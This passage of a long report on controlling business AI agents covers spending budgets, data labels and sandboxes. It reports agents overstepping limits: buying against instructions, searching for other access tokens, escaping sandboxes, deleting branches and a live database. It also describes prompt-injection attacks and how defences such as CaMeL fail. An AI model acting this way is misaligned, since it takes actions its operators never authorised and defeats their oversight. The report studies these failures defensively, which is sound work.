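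A Chinese court, by contrast, declined to enforce a chatbot's promise to pay. A user named Liang caught the chatbot giving wrong information about a university. According to City News Service, it insisted it was right and promised him 100,000 yuan if it wasn't. Liang sued the platform's developer for 9,999 yuan. The court held that AI can't form a legal intention, so the chatbot's output was not a binding offer. SUD.UA's *ИИ пообещал пользователю $14000, если его информация окажется фейком* identifies the court as the Hangzhou Internet Court and reports that it found the developer's warnings about inaccurate answers sufficient and that neither side appealed.

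The two outcomes may be compatible, because one chatbot's promise was much less believable than the other's. Few people would believe that a developer had authorised its general-purpose chatbot to bet 100,000 yuan on its own accuracy. They would much more readily believe a refund procedure from an airline's own website, or a purchase order from a company that buys bearings every month.

Most disputes never reach a court. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a shop whose chatbot gave a customer an 80 per cent discount code, although it had no authority to offer discounts. The customer paid a deposit on a large order, but the owner cancelled the order and refunded the deposit. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, describes a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer because the price was too good. Both businesses decided for themselves that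 the offer didn't bind them, but a regulator may disagree. Katie Hass, Utah's consumer protection director, says in KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* that "the chatbot did it" will not excuse deceptive practices in her state.

Consumer law won't necessarily help the manufacturer's suppliers. They are businesses, and a judge might expect them to check an unusual offer before relying on it. None of these cases decides whether they must, so the manufacturer would be unwise to assume so.

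### How a commitment budget works

Since the company may have to honour what its agent promises, the control needs to act before the promise leaves the building. The manufacturer might choose these settings:

| Part of the budget | Setting |
|---|---|
| Each order, counting everything the company would owe | $2,000 |
| All commitments in any 30 days | $20,000 |
| Commitments to any one supplier in any 30 days | $3,000 |
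| Contract length | Three months, with no automatic renewal |
| Permitted promises | Orders for standard parts at the listed price |
| Anything else | The purchasing manager decides |

The agent first fills in a form with the proposed deal's supplier, price, number of payments, any minimum purchase, and the earliest date the company can leave. If a field is empty, the software stops the order. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) illustrate the need for this in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department. In their example, a contractor asks for a flight to a conference in Sydney, and one agent passes the request to another as ordinary text. The second agent assumes the traveller is an executive from head office and books business class from the wrong airport. If the request came on a form with the airport and cabin fields empty, the booking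 agent would have to ask for those details.

The software then calculates the value of the whole commitment. A simple formula is *V* = *U* + *np* + *E*, where *U* is the upfront payment, *p* is each regular payment, *n* is the number of regular payments due before the company can leave, and *E* is any exit fee. The value of a discount is the lost revenue, and the value of a delivery date is the largest penalty the contract allows.

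Some promises have no such figure. For example, the agent might agree to cover a supplier's legal losses without limit, or to buy valves only from that supplier. The list of permitted promises exists for these cases. Any kind of promise not on the list goes to the manager, including kinds nobody thought of.

If the deal passes, the software reserves the money by deducting the deal's value from the remaining budget before the order goes out. When the supplier accepts, the software confirms the reservation. If the supplier refuses or the offer expires, the software releases the money for other orders. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a design of this kind for payments and also covers payment requests that get no answer. The payment may have gone through, so the software must check before it tries again, or the company could pay twice.

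Anything above a limit or outside the list goes to a person with the authority to approve it. Blackburn and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional company whose finance director, Jane, may approve payments up to $100,000 but needs a second approver above $25,000. She authorizes a purchasing agent to pay up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month, only to approved cloud-service vendors, and the agent may not pass this authority on. When the agent proposes a $50,000 payment to a new vendor, Jane and a second approver must both approve that exact payment. The agent's own limit stays at $5,000 for later payments.

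### Three deals that slip past a simple limit

Suppose the manufacturer has no such budget and only limits each of its agent's card payments to $500. The agent finds a drawing-conversion service at $450 a month with a twelve-month minimum. Every payment is under the limit, so the agent can sign up, and the company then owes 12 × $450 = $5,400. With the formula, the software would compare $5,400 with the $2,000 order limit and hold the deal. If the contract were monthly with one month's notice, the company would owe at most two payments, or $900, which is within the order limit. The deal would still go to the manager because it isn't an order for standard parts.

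The agent could also divide a purchase. If it needs $4,800 of steel plate and orders above $2,000 require approval, it can place three orders of $1,600. It may do this without trying to evade the rule, because it has learned from a rejected order that smaller ones go through and someone has told it to avoid delays. The supplier limit stops the second order, which would bring the total to $3,200. But the agent could still spread the orders across suppliers, and the limit could also block unrelated purchases from the same supplier. To do better, the software would have to group orders by purpose, which is harder than adding up amounts.

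The third failure needs two agents. One buys parts and the other buys office supplies, and they share a budget with $1,000 left. Both check the balance at 9.00, see $1,000, and spend $800 each. Together they exceed the budget by $600, although each spent less than the balance it saw. With reservations, the software handles one request at a time. The first request reserves $800 and leaves $200, so the second fails. Blackburn and colleagues work through the same problem with two $4,000 requests and $5,000 left.

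How the period is defined also matters. If the $20,000 limit applied to calendar months, the agent could commit $20,000 on 31 March and another $20,000 on 1 April. A limit over any 30-day period prevents this.

### When authority changes during a negotiation

In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company sends a purchasing agent to an online marketplace to buy server hardware and authorises it to spend up to $20,000. Maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Meanwhile, the responsible manager realises she meant $10,000 and corrects the limit in the company's access system. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal for more than $10,000. The company's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process.

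The agent stayed within the limit it had read. The mistake was to check authority when work started instead of when the deal closed. Reserving the money could lead to the same mistake if the software set aside $15,000 on the first day and never compared it with the new limit. The ordering system should check the current limit again immediately before it sends the final acceptance. Lowering the limit should cancel any reservation above the new one.

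Reid and colleagues suggest two further safeguards that depend on the marketplace. Before a deal becomes final, both agents could send a structured confirmation of its terms. This would give people something to review and might expose a misunderstanding, since two companies may mean different things by "deadline" in their forms. The marketplace could also impose a clearance period, during which either company can withdraw. Both safeguards slow down trade, but the buyer can't undo a completed deal by itself.

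The document-signing renewal that OpenAI describes is a harder case. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, so checking the limit again at the last moment would change nothing. An employee would recognise the renewal as a new commitment and refer it to someone else, but the agent may infer that it supports its task.

On the manufacturer's form, a renewal isn't an order for standard parts, so it would go to the manager. But if the agent fills in the form, the renewal might not reach the manager, because the agent could enter it as "signing service, one year, listed price" without mentioning a contract. It would be safer for the software to take the terms from the supplier's quotation or the company's register of contracts, and to send purchases from any vendor with a recurring charge to the manager.

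### What signed records can prove

The seller can't see even a well-designed budget, only a valid account and an order. In an example from Luitel (2026), *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys one. The retailer's records show an order from the user's account, the agent provider's records show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's records show the charge. All three may be accurate, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

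Signed payment mandates are meant to supply that connection. A mandate records what the user has authorised and carries a digital signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses such mandates. Blackburn and colleagues explain that AP2 ties a mandate to the contents of a transaction, so the mandate would no longer match if the contents were changed. According to Luitel, AP2's records can show the limits the user approved and the information each participant received if there is a dispute.

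A "search only" mandate could have let the retailer refuse the shirt order. But someone has to turn the user's words into that rule, and a signature can't prove that the rule matches what the user meant. Luitel therefore recommends keeping the original request with the approved rule. He also notes that AP2 does not specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence.

The Provable Authority design aims to prove more by issuing a credential for each payment and checking ten conditions before the payment goes ahead. It issues the credential, which works once and for that payment only, after the money is reserved and any required approvals are in place. All ten conditions must hold, including that the agent is the registered one, the company's grant of authority is still valid, and the credential is valid and unused. If someone changes the supplier's bank account after approval,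 the credential no longer matches the payment.

Executives of ChainIT, the company behind the design, wrote the paper, and they report no trial. They acknowledge that a manager with full authority may still approve a fraudulent invoice and that an outside database may be wrong. They also warn that if the software accepts a recent copy of the company's authority record instead of checking it live, the agent may spend under authority that the company has just withdrawn.

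Both systems act mainly at the point of payment, which limits their control over commitments. The payment system could block the first $450 of a year-long subscription, but the agent may already have accepted the contract by email, and the company would still owe $5,400. The Legal Context Protocol addresses commitments more directly. According to PYMNTS, it records the terms a merchant offered and what the agent agreed to, and it halts large or unfamiliar purchases until a person approves them.

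The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would address part of this by directing NIST, the US standards institute, to identify or develop ways to verify that a user gave an agent authority. Luitel notes that the bill would not expressly require a chain of evidence across all the companies involved. NIST's early work excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, which would include many of the agents that place orders with a retailer.

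In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) instead propose changing the law to create a new type of company, run by AI systems and owned by people. The company could make a contract only by presenting a secure digital certificate, and its AI managers could give other AI systems narrower permissions. Suppliers have little reason to ask for such a certificate now, but they would then have good reason to, because there would be no contract without it.

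### A budget is not permission for everything inside it

A person who tells an agent to book a holiday for less than $3,000 has agreed only to a spending limit. PYMNTS points out that the agent might then choose a non-refundable fare, add insurance and spread the trip over several charges without asking. Even if the total came to $2,900, the customer could have good reason to complain. The same objection applies to the document-signing renewal.

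This objection is right about money limits, which is why there is a list of permitted promises. The software should check separately whether the agent may make this kind of deal and whether the company can afford it. For the holiday, the agent could need consent for any non-refundable booking but be free to choose the airline.

No list can or should cover every choice, though. Implied authority leaves some room for judgement in law, as with the $95 courier, and an agent that had to ask about every choice would again wear people out with approval requests. The company can instead require the agent to ask only about choices that are hard to undo. If the agent picks the wrong brand of gloves, the manufacturer can return them, but it can't recover a non-refundable deposit on custom castings. Correcting a mistaken choice between two refundable products takes some time, which is a reasonable trade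 for not having to review the choice beforehand.

Sellers may not accept the distinction. Thubron reports in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors* that the American retailer's terms treat purchases by a customer's authorised shopping agent as "transactions authorized by you", though customers can still return goods under its usual policy. If an industrial supplier adopted similar terms, it would treat the manufacturer as having authorised every purchase within the agent's budget, and perhaps some outside it. The manufacturer should read the supplier's terms before letting its agent open an account.

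### Do agents respect a budget by themselves?

A budget that exists only in the agent's instructions is advisory. Most of the models Li and colleagues tested often broke explicit rules that conflicted with a target. This finding concerns rules in general and doesn't estimate how often purchasing agents overspend.

Simulations of shared resources bear more directly on shared budgets. Reid and colleagues describe GovSim, a benchmark in which groups of language models share a renewable resource, such as a fishery or a pasture, or face a similar problem with pollution. With neutral instructions, the models in most rounds used up the resource quickly, although a sustainable strategy was available. None of them had a purchasing limit, but the result suggests that agents sharing one pool of money will not reliably leave enough for one another. This favours reservations over a shared balance that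 each agent only reads.

Evidence from real purchases is mostly anecdotal. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping agent that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. More encouragingly, Reid and colleagues report that agents from the company Pactum negotiate at scale with human representatives of Walmart's suppliers, within set parameters. This shows that a large company finds bounded negotiation workable, but they give no figures for how often the agents reach their bounds or agree to something the bounds don't cover.

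### What a budget leaves open

Even if the manufacturer's budget works perfectly, the agent can commit up to $20,000 in any 30 days to standard parts that nobody needs, with no single order above $2,000 and no supplier receiving more than $3,000. The company can reduce the $20,000 total by lowering the limit or reading the order log more often. Managers can plan for that maximum, which applies only to orders that go through the form.

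There is no comparable maximum for promises made outside the ordering system. The agent may write to a supplier that the company "will of course cover the storage costs", and the ordering system will never process that sentence. The manufacturer could restrict the agent's email to templates, but the agent would then be much less useful when a delivery is 20 bearings short. A reviewer model could look for promises in free text, but reviewer models make errors.

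The agent can also commit the company by failing to pass on a message. Suppose a supplier emails that its maintenance contract will renew for a year unless the company objects within 30 days. The agent files the email under "supplier notices", nobody objects, and the company owes another year. Mondaq warns that a chatbot can receive a message with legal effect and fail to forward it to the right place. A commitment budget controls what the agent sends, so it would not prevent this. The company would need a separate rule that the agent pass every message about renewal, termination or changed terms to a person.

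An experiment could measure how much these openings matter. Agents would handle several months of simulated purchasing for a company, all with the same budget. Some would see the budget only in their instructions, some could also look up the remaining balance, and the rest would have to reserve money through software they couldn't bypass. The test cases would include long subscriptions with small payments, purchases that are easy to split, simultaneous orders from a shared budget, and renewals that look like ordinary invoices. Professional buyers would then read all the orders and messages, without knowing which budget setup each agent had, and record what a supplier could reasonably claim the company had promised.

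The test would mainly measure the value of promises made beyond the budget and the number of legitimate purchases that the controls blocked. It should also record where the software failed to recognise a commitment. If most failures came from the agent filling in the form wrongly, the company could take the terms directly from the supplier's documents, but if most came from free-form email, better arithmetic in the budget would help very little. The test would need to be fairly large, because a system that caught every one of 300 hidden commitments could still have a true miss rate of about 1 per cent.

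Only a court ruling, not an experiment, can settle which of those promises a supplier could enforce. The case would have to be a dispute between two businesses in which an AI agent had accepted a contract by email and exceeded a limit the supplier had never seen. Until a court in its country decides such a case, the manufacturer would be prudent to assume that the contract binds it.

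## Do data labels still protect information once an agent has read it?

An email can do harm by disclosing confidential information even if it doesn't commit the company to anything. An "internal only" label can stop the manufacturer's agent from attaching the week's payment list to a reply. But suppose the agent reads the list, then writes to Hartmann Seals that it will be paid next week because the company is paying Hartmann Steel $31,000 first. The email has no attachment and no label, so the mail system lets it through.

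Labels can still protect information after an agent has read it, but only if software outside the model attaches them to whatever the agent writes. Companies developed data classification for files that people open, store and send, but an agent takes information out of files and puts it into new sentences.

### How an agent leaks information without an attacker

Agents often read more than a task needs. Hartmann asked about one row of the payment list, but the accounting system may return every row. An agent can also combine records that reveal little separately. For example, a delivery schedule and a list of cancelled orders can together show which supplier the company is about to drop. Or an agent can give a correct answer to the wrong person, such as by telling a warehouse supervisor why a colleague's medical claim is late.

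*Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents for mistakes like these. Each of its 117 scenarios had a simulated set of personal apps, an everyday request, some items that the agent's message had to include and others that it had to leave out. None involved an attempt to trick the agent. In one run, a user asked Claude Opus 4.7 to check his to-do list and send his colleague Nora a quick message with what remained. It sent her all twelve items, including errands involving the plumber, the vet and the dry-cleaner.

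On average, the agents leaked something in 67.9 per cent of scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked in 13.7 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 98.3 per cent, although Gemini was the best at including the required items. A company therefore can't judge how well an agent protects information by how well it completes tasks. But Goel and Gurevych had searched for scenarios that made other models leak, and they warn that the rates are useful for ranking the agents, not for estimating how often they would leak in real use.

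*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks closer to the manufacturer's. Nine models wrote messages to managers, staff, colleagues and outsiders, using documents that mixed information the recipient needed with information the recipient shouldn't have. GPT-5 disclosed at least one sensitive item in 27.8 per cent of the 125 tasks. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, 15.8 per cent, but it passed on only about half of the information recipients needed.

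GPT-5 leaked in 36 per cent of messages to superiors and 17 per cent of messages to people outside the company. If the invoice agent behaved the same way, its weekly report to the managing director should get at least as much attention as its emails to suppliers. GPT-5's leak rate nearly doubled when users listed useful sources for it without first removing the sensitive ones. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 also leaked more than smaller ones, perhaps because they missed less of what was in the documents. The pattern is more useful than the exact rates, because newer models have since replaced all of these, and another model wrote the documents and scored the results.

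### Do instructions help?

Goel and Gurevych had three models name the recipient and what would be appropriate for them before writing. Leaks fell from 51.7 to 16.2 per cent of the runs in which the agent attempted the task, and the agents included the required information more often. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5 a similar instruction, but leaks fell only from 27.8 to 22.1 per cent of tasks, and the share of necessary information it passed on fell from 93 to 85 per cent. Part of the difference may be because the two tests used different models and Fu's documents were long and untidy.

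The manufacturer should probably use such an instruction, because it costs almost nothing. But the instruction is only advisory, and even in the better result, about one in six attempts at these difficult tasks leaked information. Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, also argue that if the model decides whether a request raises a privacy question, someone can avoid the check by disguising the request. They therefore want software to run the check every time the agent writes or shares something.

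### From the label on a file to the check at sending

The company first has to assign the labels. A simple scheme uses levels such as "public", "internal" and "confidential". A more exact scheme lists the people who may read each item. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an email's sender and recipients can serve as its list of readers. Shim and colleagues assign labels according to where a record came from, so the agent doesn't have to recognise sensitive content. The manufacturer could likewise have the payroll system label everything it produces "payroll staff only".

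Next, software checks the label when the agent asks to read a record. The agent can't reveal a record it has never seen, so this is the safest place to stop a leak. OpenAI advises companies to limit what an agent reads as well as what it sends.

After the agent reads a record, the harness keeps the record's label with the conversation and attaches it to anything the agent then writes. The harness can't determine from the model's calculations which document influenced which sentence, so the cautious approach is to treat every sentence as influenced by every document the agent has read.

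Finally, the mail tool compares the label with the destination. Under the policy Costa and colleagues describe, a message may go out only if every recipient is a permitted reader of its contents. If the agent confused the two Hartmanns and tried to send Hartmann Seals's account details to Hartmann Steel, this check would block the message because Hartmann Steel is not a permitted reader of that record. Limiting which servers the agent can contact would not catch the mistake. As *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out, an agent that is allowed to send email can put sensitive data in a plausible email.

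### When Copilot summarised confidential emails

A label doesn't protect information if the software fails to check it. Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat answers questions using a worker's emails and documents, and companies can set a data loss prevention policy to keep content with certain labels away from it. Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised* reports that an error in Microsoft's code let the chat feature summarise confidential emails in users' Drafts and Sent Items folders. The problem came to light on 21 January, and Microsoft began deploying a fix in early February. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* (2026) records the incident under 18 February.

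Microsoft acknowledged in a service notice, quoted by Windows Central, that Copilot was summarising messages with a sensitivity label even where the customer had configured a policy. In a later statement to Windows Report (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*), the company stressed that the users had written these emails themselves and that nobody had gained access to anything they weren't already authorised to see. It also conceded that Copilot was meant to exclude protected content.

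Both accounts can be true. The author of a confidential email is allowed to read it, but her company may have good reasons to keep it away from an AI assistant. If a summary doesn't inherit the email's label, for example, she could paste it into a message to a supplier and no later check would detect it. The incident was a malfunction, so it isn't part of the residual gap, but the manufacturer could test for similar faults with little effort. It could put a harmless email labelled "confidential" in every folder its agent can reach, then ask the agent to summarise each one. It should repeat the test after every software update.

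### The strictest label, and what it costs

When an agent uses several documents, the standard rule is that its output takes the strictest label among them. If it reads nine public documents and one confidential one, whatever it writes next is confidential. With lists of readers, the output's readers are the people who appear on every list. For example, the finance manager, the purchasing manager and a clerk may read the payment list, while the two managers and the company's lawyer may read a supply contract:

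{finance manager, purchasing manager, clerk} ∩ {finance manager, purchasing manager, lawyer} = {finance manager, purchasing manager}

A summary of both documents may go only to the two managers. The rule is easy to enforce, and it still works when the agent paraphrases because it does not depend on the wording.

It also blocks a great deal of harmless work. Suppose 5 per cent of the manufacturer's documents are confidential and the agent reads 20 at random before it writes to a supplier. Each document has a 95 per cent chance of not being confidential, so the chance that the agent reads at least one confidential document is

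1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64.

The software would therefore block about 64 per cent of these emails, including many that contained nothing from the confidential document. Agents don't read documents at random, and one that works mainly with invoices might seldom open a confidential contract. But labels accumulate during a session. If the agent reads three documents per invoice and handles 40 invoices a day in one continuous session, it will read 120 documents, and the chance that at least one is confidential is more than 99 per cent. If the harness starts a new session for each invoice, the chance is about 14 per cent per session.

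The company can also label smaller pieces of data. Costa and colleagues let each field of a record have its own label, so an invoice's due date could go to the supplier even if the approver's comments could not. They also describe a method from other researchers that identifies which documents influenced an answer, has the model write the answer again from those alone, and gives the new answer only those documents' labels.

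### FIDES: letting the agent use data it can't see

A more ambitious remedy is to let the agent handle a document without reading it. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES that does this with variables, which are named containers for data. Suppose the agent asks for Hartmann Seals's payment record. FIDES can store the sensitive fields in a variable and show the agent only its name, such as "payment_record_1". The agent can then tell the mail tool to insert the variable's contents into an email to Hartmann. Since the agent never reads the contents, they don't affect the label on the rest of its work, and the mail tool can check the variable's own label against the recipient.

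If the agent needs a summary, it can send the variable to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The summary comes back in another variable with its own label. The agent can also read a variable directly, but everything it does afterwards takes on that variable's label.

FIDES labels data by trustworthiness as well as confidentiality, so that text from an outsider can't trigger a payment. Costa and colleagues tested it with AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in emails and files. An unprotected agent carried out 152 of the planted instructions. FIDES without its label checks carried out 21, and with the checks it carried out none.

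The security came at a price. With the model GPT-4o and no attacks, the agents completed these shares of their tasks:

| Kind of task | No label checks | Label checks on an ordinary agent | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office email and calendar | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messages | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

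Variables recovered part of the performance lost to the checks in every group except travel, where the model often used them incorrectly. A stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's travel score to 68 per cent. The banking result is more worrying for the manufacturer, because an invoice is a file from an outsider that asks for money. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES should prevent when the file may come from an attacker.

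These results are limited evidence about privacy. In the tests, FIDES hid data only if it was untrusted, regardless of whether it was confidential, and the failures it prevented were attacks. A system that resists planted instructions may still let an agent tell Nora about the plumber.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading anything

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, separates planning from reading outside data more strictly. One model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model with no tools reads the outside data (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025). An interpreter, software that carries out the plan step by step, records where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against the company's policies. If a hidden sentence in an invoice changes the recipient of a report, the interpreter can block the report because the new address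 came from an untrusted source.

*Open Challenges* says CaMeL performs comparably to an undefended agent on ordinary tasks, but other researchers who ran it got much worse results. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against an adapted version of CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the paper's own system completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) also reports that CaMeL blocked every attack when its policy checks were on, but the number of completed tasks fell steeply. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded on one of the models. Although both reruns come from researchers with rival designs, and adapting someone else's software can hurt its performance, both found that CaMeL is very secure but fails to complete many ordinary tasks.

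The design itself causes some of the lost work. If a plan can't change after the agent reads the delivery note, the planner must foresee a short delivery and write a branch for it. An attacker can exploit such a branch. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that separating the models fixes the possible actions and their order, but false content can still influence the values inside those actions. A forged delivery note could lead the second model to report that all 100 bearings arrived, and the plan would then follow its approved branch and pay in full.

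### Later designs and the work they recover

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) argues that counting only completed tasks undervalues label tracking. A company would not let an unprotected agent send messages or make payments without approval, so the paper also measures how much an agent can finish before it has to ask someone. Its agent, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and gives the model the labels and policies that apply, so that it can plan around them. Using o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 per cent of AgentDojo tasks with no human approval, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 24.3 per cent for an ordinary agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

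Shim and colleagues give more direct evidence on privacy. Their system, FLOWSEAL, labels records by owner and checks every tool call that writes or shares data. They tested it against people who were trying to get private information from an agent. Between 0 and 3.3 per cent of the protected items leaked, depending on the test. The agent completed 72.4 per cent of legitimate tasks, compared with 75.9 per cent for the best alternative that relied on instructions. This reduction is much smaller than CaMeL's, though the tasks were different. Because the requesters were hostile, the test doesn't show how FLOWSEAL would affect an agent that reveals too much when nobody is trying to extract information.

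### Who may lower a label

Declassification means lowering a label so that information can go to more people. Without it, an agent that has read one confidential document could never tell a supplier that its payment will arrive on Friday. The person who authorises it should normally be someone who is responsible for the data and could properly have sent it herself. The finance manager could release a payment date, while someone in human resources would have to release anything from a medical claim. Neither the agent nor a clerk whose only interest is finishing the task should lower labels on their own authority.

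Kolluri and colleagues would have a person approve each message separately. Their agent can ask a user to vouch once for an untrusted email, which might save ten approvals if the email lists ten jobs. They deliberately offer no equivalent for confidential data, because whether to release it depends so much on the situation. The finance manager would therefore approve a specific sentence to a specific supplier. If the agent wrote 40 outside emails a day and read 20 random documents before each, she would get about 26 requests a day and might soon approve them without reading.

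Costa and colleagues propose a way to avoid some of those requests. An isolated model reads the confidential document and may answer only "yes" or "no", or choose from a short list. An answer to "Has the company paid this invoice?" reveals very little, so a policy could release it automatically. The company would have to limit the number of questions, because ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities, enough to locate a salary within about $100 in a range of $100,000. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests, so its practical value is uncertain.

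FLOWSEAL uses a model to make the decision, but gives it only the protected records and the proposed message. A requester can't argue with the model because it doesn't receive the conversation. It can still misjudge a subtle paraphrase, and Shim and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on the model's judgment.

Some policies also declassify data without asking anyone. In the tests by Kolluri and colleagues, an agent could send data if every recipient was a permitted reader, or if no untrusted text had influenced the decision to send. The second condition helps against attackers, since a message that no outsider influenced is presumably intentional, but it would let through many honest mistakes. If the finance manager tells the agent to send Hartmann Seals an update and the agent includes details of payments to other suppliers, the message would pass because no untrusted text influenced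 it. A company that worries about oversharing should check the recipients every time.

### The objection from context

Even a perfectly tracked label may not show who should receive the data. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may properly share with a physician but would not expect a bank's loan officer to see. A "confidential" label treats both recipients alike, so it either blocks a message the patient needs or allows one she would object to.

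This objection comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum published in 2004. It holds that a flow of information respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Fu and colleagues list five things that describe a flow: who the data is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of data it is, and the transmission principle, which is the condition under which it is shared. Changing any of these can make a proper flow improper. The manufacturer may send an employee's medical claim to its insurer for reimbursement, but not to help set her premium.

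Filtering out sensitive content without considering context can also remove information the task requires. In an experiment by Goel and Gurevych, a separate model removed sensitive content from an agent's messages without being given the task. Leaks fell from 37.7 to 10.2 per cent, but the share of messages with all the required information fell from 63.3 to 22.5 per cent. The model identified sensitive content itself instead of using labels, but a company that relied on a few sensitivity levels would probably see a similar loss.

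Defenders of labels can reply that a label can list permitted readers instead of giving a level. Such a list takes account of the recipient, and the company can set a different one for each kind of data and each person it concerns. Then the physician would receive the medical data but the loan officer would not, and Hartmann Seals would be the only supplier that could see its bank details.

The purpose of a message is harder to express. The manufacturer could label medical claims "insurer, for reimbursement only", but the software would need to determine each message's purpose to enforce the label. The agent could state the purpose, but it might state the wrong one. The harness could instead take the purpose from the workflow, and allow claims to reach the insurer only through the reimbursement form. This works for routine business, but for an unusual request, somebody has to judge whether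 the disclosure is appropriate. Goel and Gurevych note that the answer may differ between cultures and organisations.

So the objection is very strong against sensitivity levels and weaker against lists of readers. A sensible arrangement would let the agent send information only to readers on the relevant list, and ask it to consider whether to withhold the information from a particular reader on that list.

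### What labels leave open

Label tracking protects only data that has a label. Suppose someone saves a scanned supply contract to a shared drive without one. The manufacturer could treat every unlabelled file as confidential, but if 5 per cent of its documents are confidential and another 10 per cent have no label, an agent that reads 20 documents at random would then have a 96 per cent chance of reading at least one that is treated as confidential. Treating unlabelled files as harmless would let the agent keep sending emails, but it would expose the contract. The company would have to label the old files in the folders its agent uses, or keep the agent out of those folders.

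Information can also escape through inference. The strictest-label rule never gives a combination a stricter label than its strictest part, although the combination may reveal more. The delivery schedule and the list of cancelled orders might both be "internal", but together they could show that the company is about to drop a supplier, which only two managers should know. The agent's actions can reveal secrets too. If it reads the confidential plan and stops ordering from that supplier, the supplier can guess that it is being dropped. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that FIDES does not prevent such indirect disclosure. Preventing it completely would mean forbidding almost any outside action after the agent had read something secret.

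A permitted reader can also be the wrong recipient for a particular request. The manufacturer's outside accountant is allowed to see every supplier's prices for the annual audit. If she asks the agent for them in March because another client is negotiating with the same suppliers, she is still on the list of permitted readers. Unlike spending under a limit, this loss has no natural maximum, because one email can reveal everything its recipient is allowed to read.

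None of the experiments so far has tested whether tracked labels reduce oversharing. Costa, Kolluri, Shim and their respective colleagues tested tracked labels against attackers, while Goel and Gurevych, and Fu and colleagues, tested oversharing without them. A combined test would be fairly simple. The workplace tasks by Fu and colleagues already mark each item as necessary or sensitive for its recipient, and researchers could turn those marks into lists of permitted readers. They could then have the same agents do the tasks with a privacy instruction, with tracked labels, and with both.

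The researchers should also remove or falsify some of the labels, since no company labels its data perfectly, and include items that are harmless alone but sensitive in combination. People who manage such records professionally would judge the messages. The researchers would count improper disclosures, the necessary information that arrived, and the declassification requests that someone had to answer.

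The manufacturer would have good reason to pay for tracked labels if they stopped most of the leaks while recipients still got about nine tenths of what they needed, as they did from GPT-5 without protection. If the leaks fell mainly because fewer messages went out, the manufacturer would do better to change the accounting system so that a question about one invoice returns only that invoice.

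## Can a sandbox stop dangerous shortcuts without stopping the work?

An accounting system that returns one invoice at a time limits what an agent can read, but only while the agent uses the system as the company intended. With an administrator's password, the agent may be able to read or delete every record. A sandbox is meant to keep such passwords, and the systems they open, out of the agent's reach. This is fairly easy for things the agent never needs, but harder for the accounting system and the bank, which the pump manufacturer's agent needs every day.

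### What makes a shortcut dangerous

Only some ways round an obstacle are dangerous shortcuts. When the nightly backup locked the database, the invoice agent could have waited ten minutes and tried again without harm. Stopping the backup was dangerous because it put the company's data at risk and nobody had authorised it, since a password left in an old script by mistake doesn't count as permission.

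gu-log (2026), a website that summarises an incident log from Anthropic, describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching settings and configuration files for other access tokens. (A token is a string of characters that software accepts in place of a password.) Anthropic's reviewer model blocked the search. The log that Anthropic published also includes an agent that a user had asked to "clean up old branches" of some code, and that tried to delete branches on the shared server as well. Nothing had stood in this agent's way, so it was overeager but wasn't taking a shortcut. A sandbox with no spare tokens in it would have defeated the search for tokens, but it would not have prevented the deletions if the agent needed access to the server for its normal work.

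Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Some of Anthropic's own models have escaped a sandbox to finish a task. A list of forbidden actions will always be incomplete, which is a good reason to list what an agent may reach instead.

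### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. PocketOS kept the database with Railway, a cloud hosting company.

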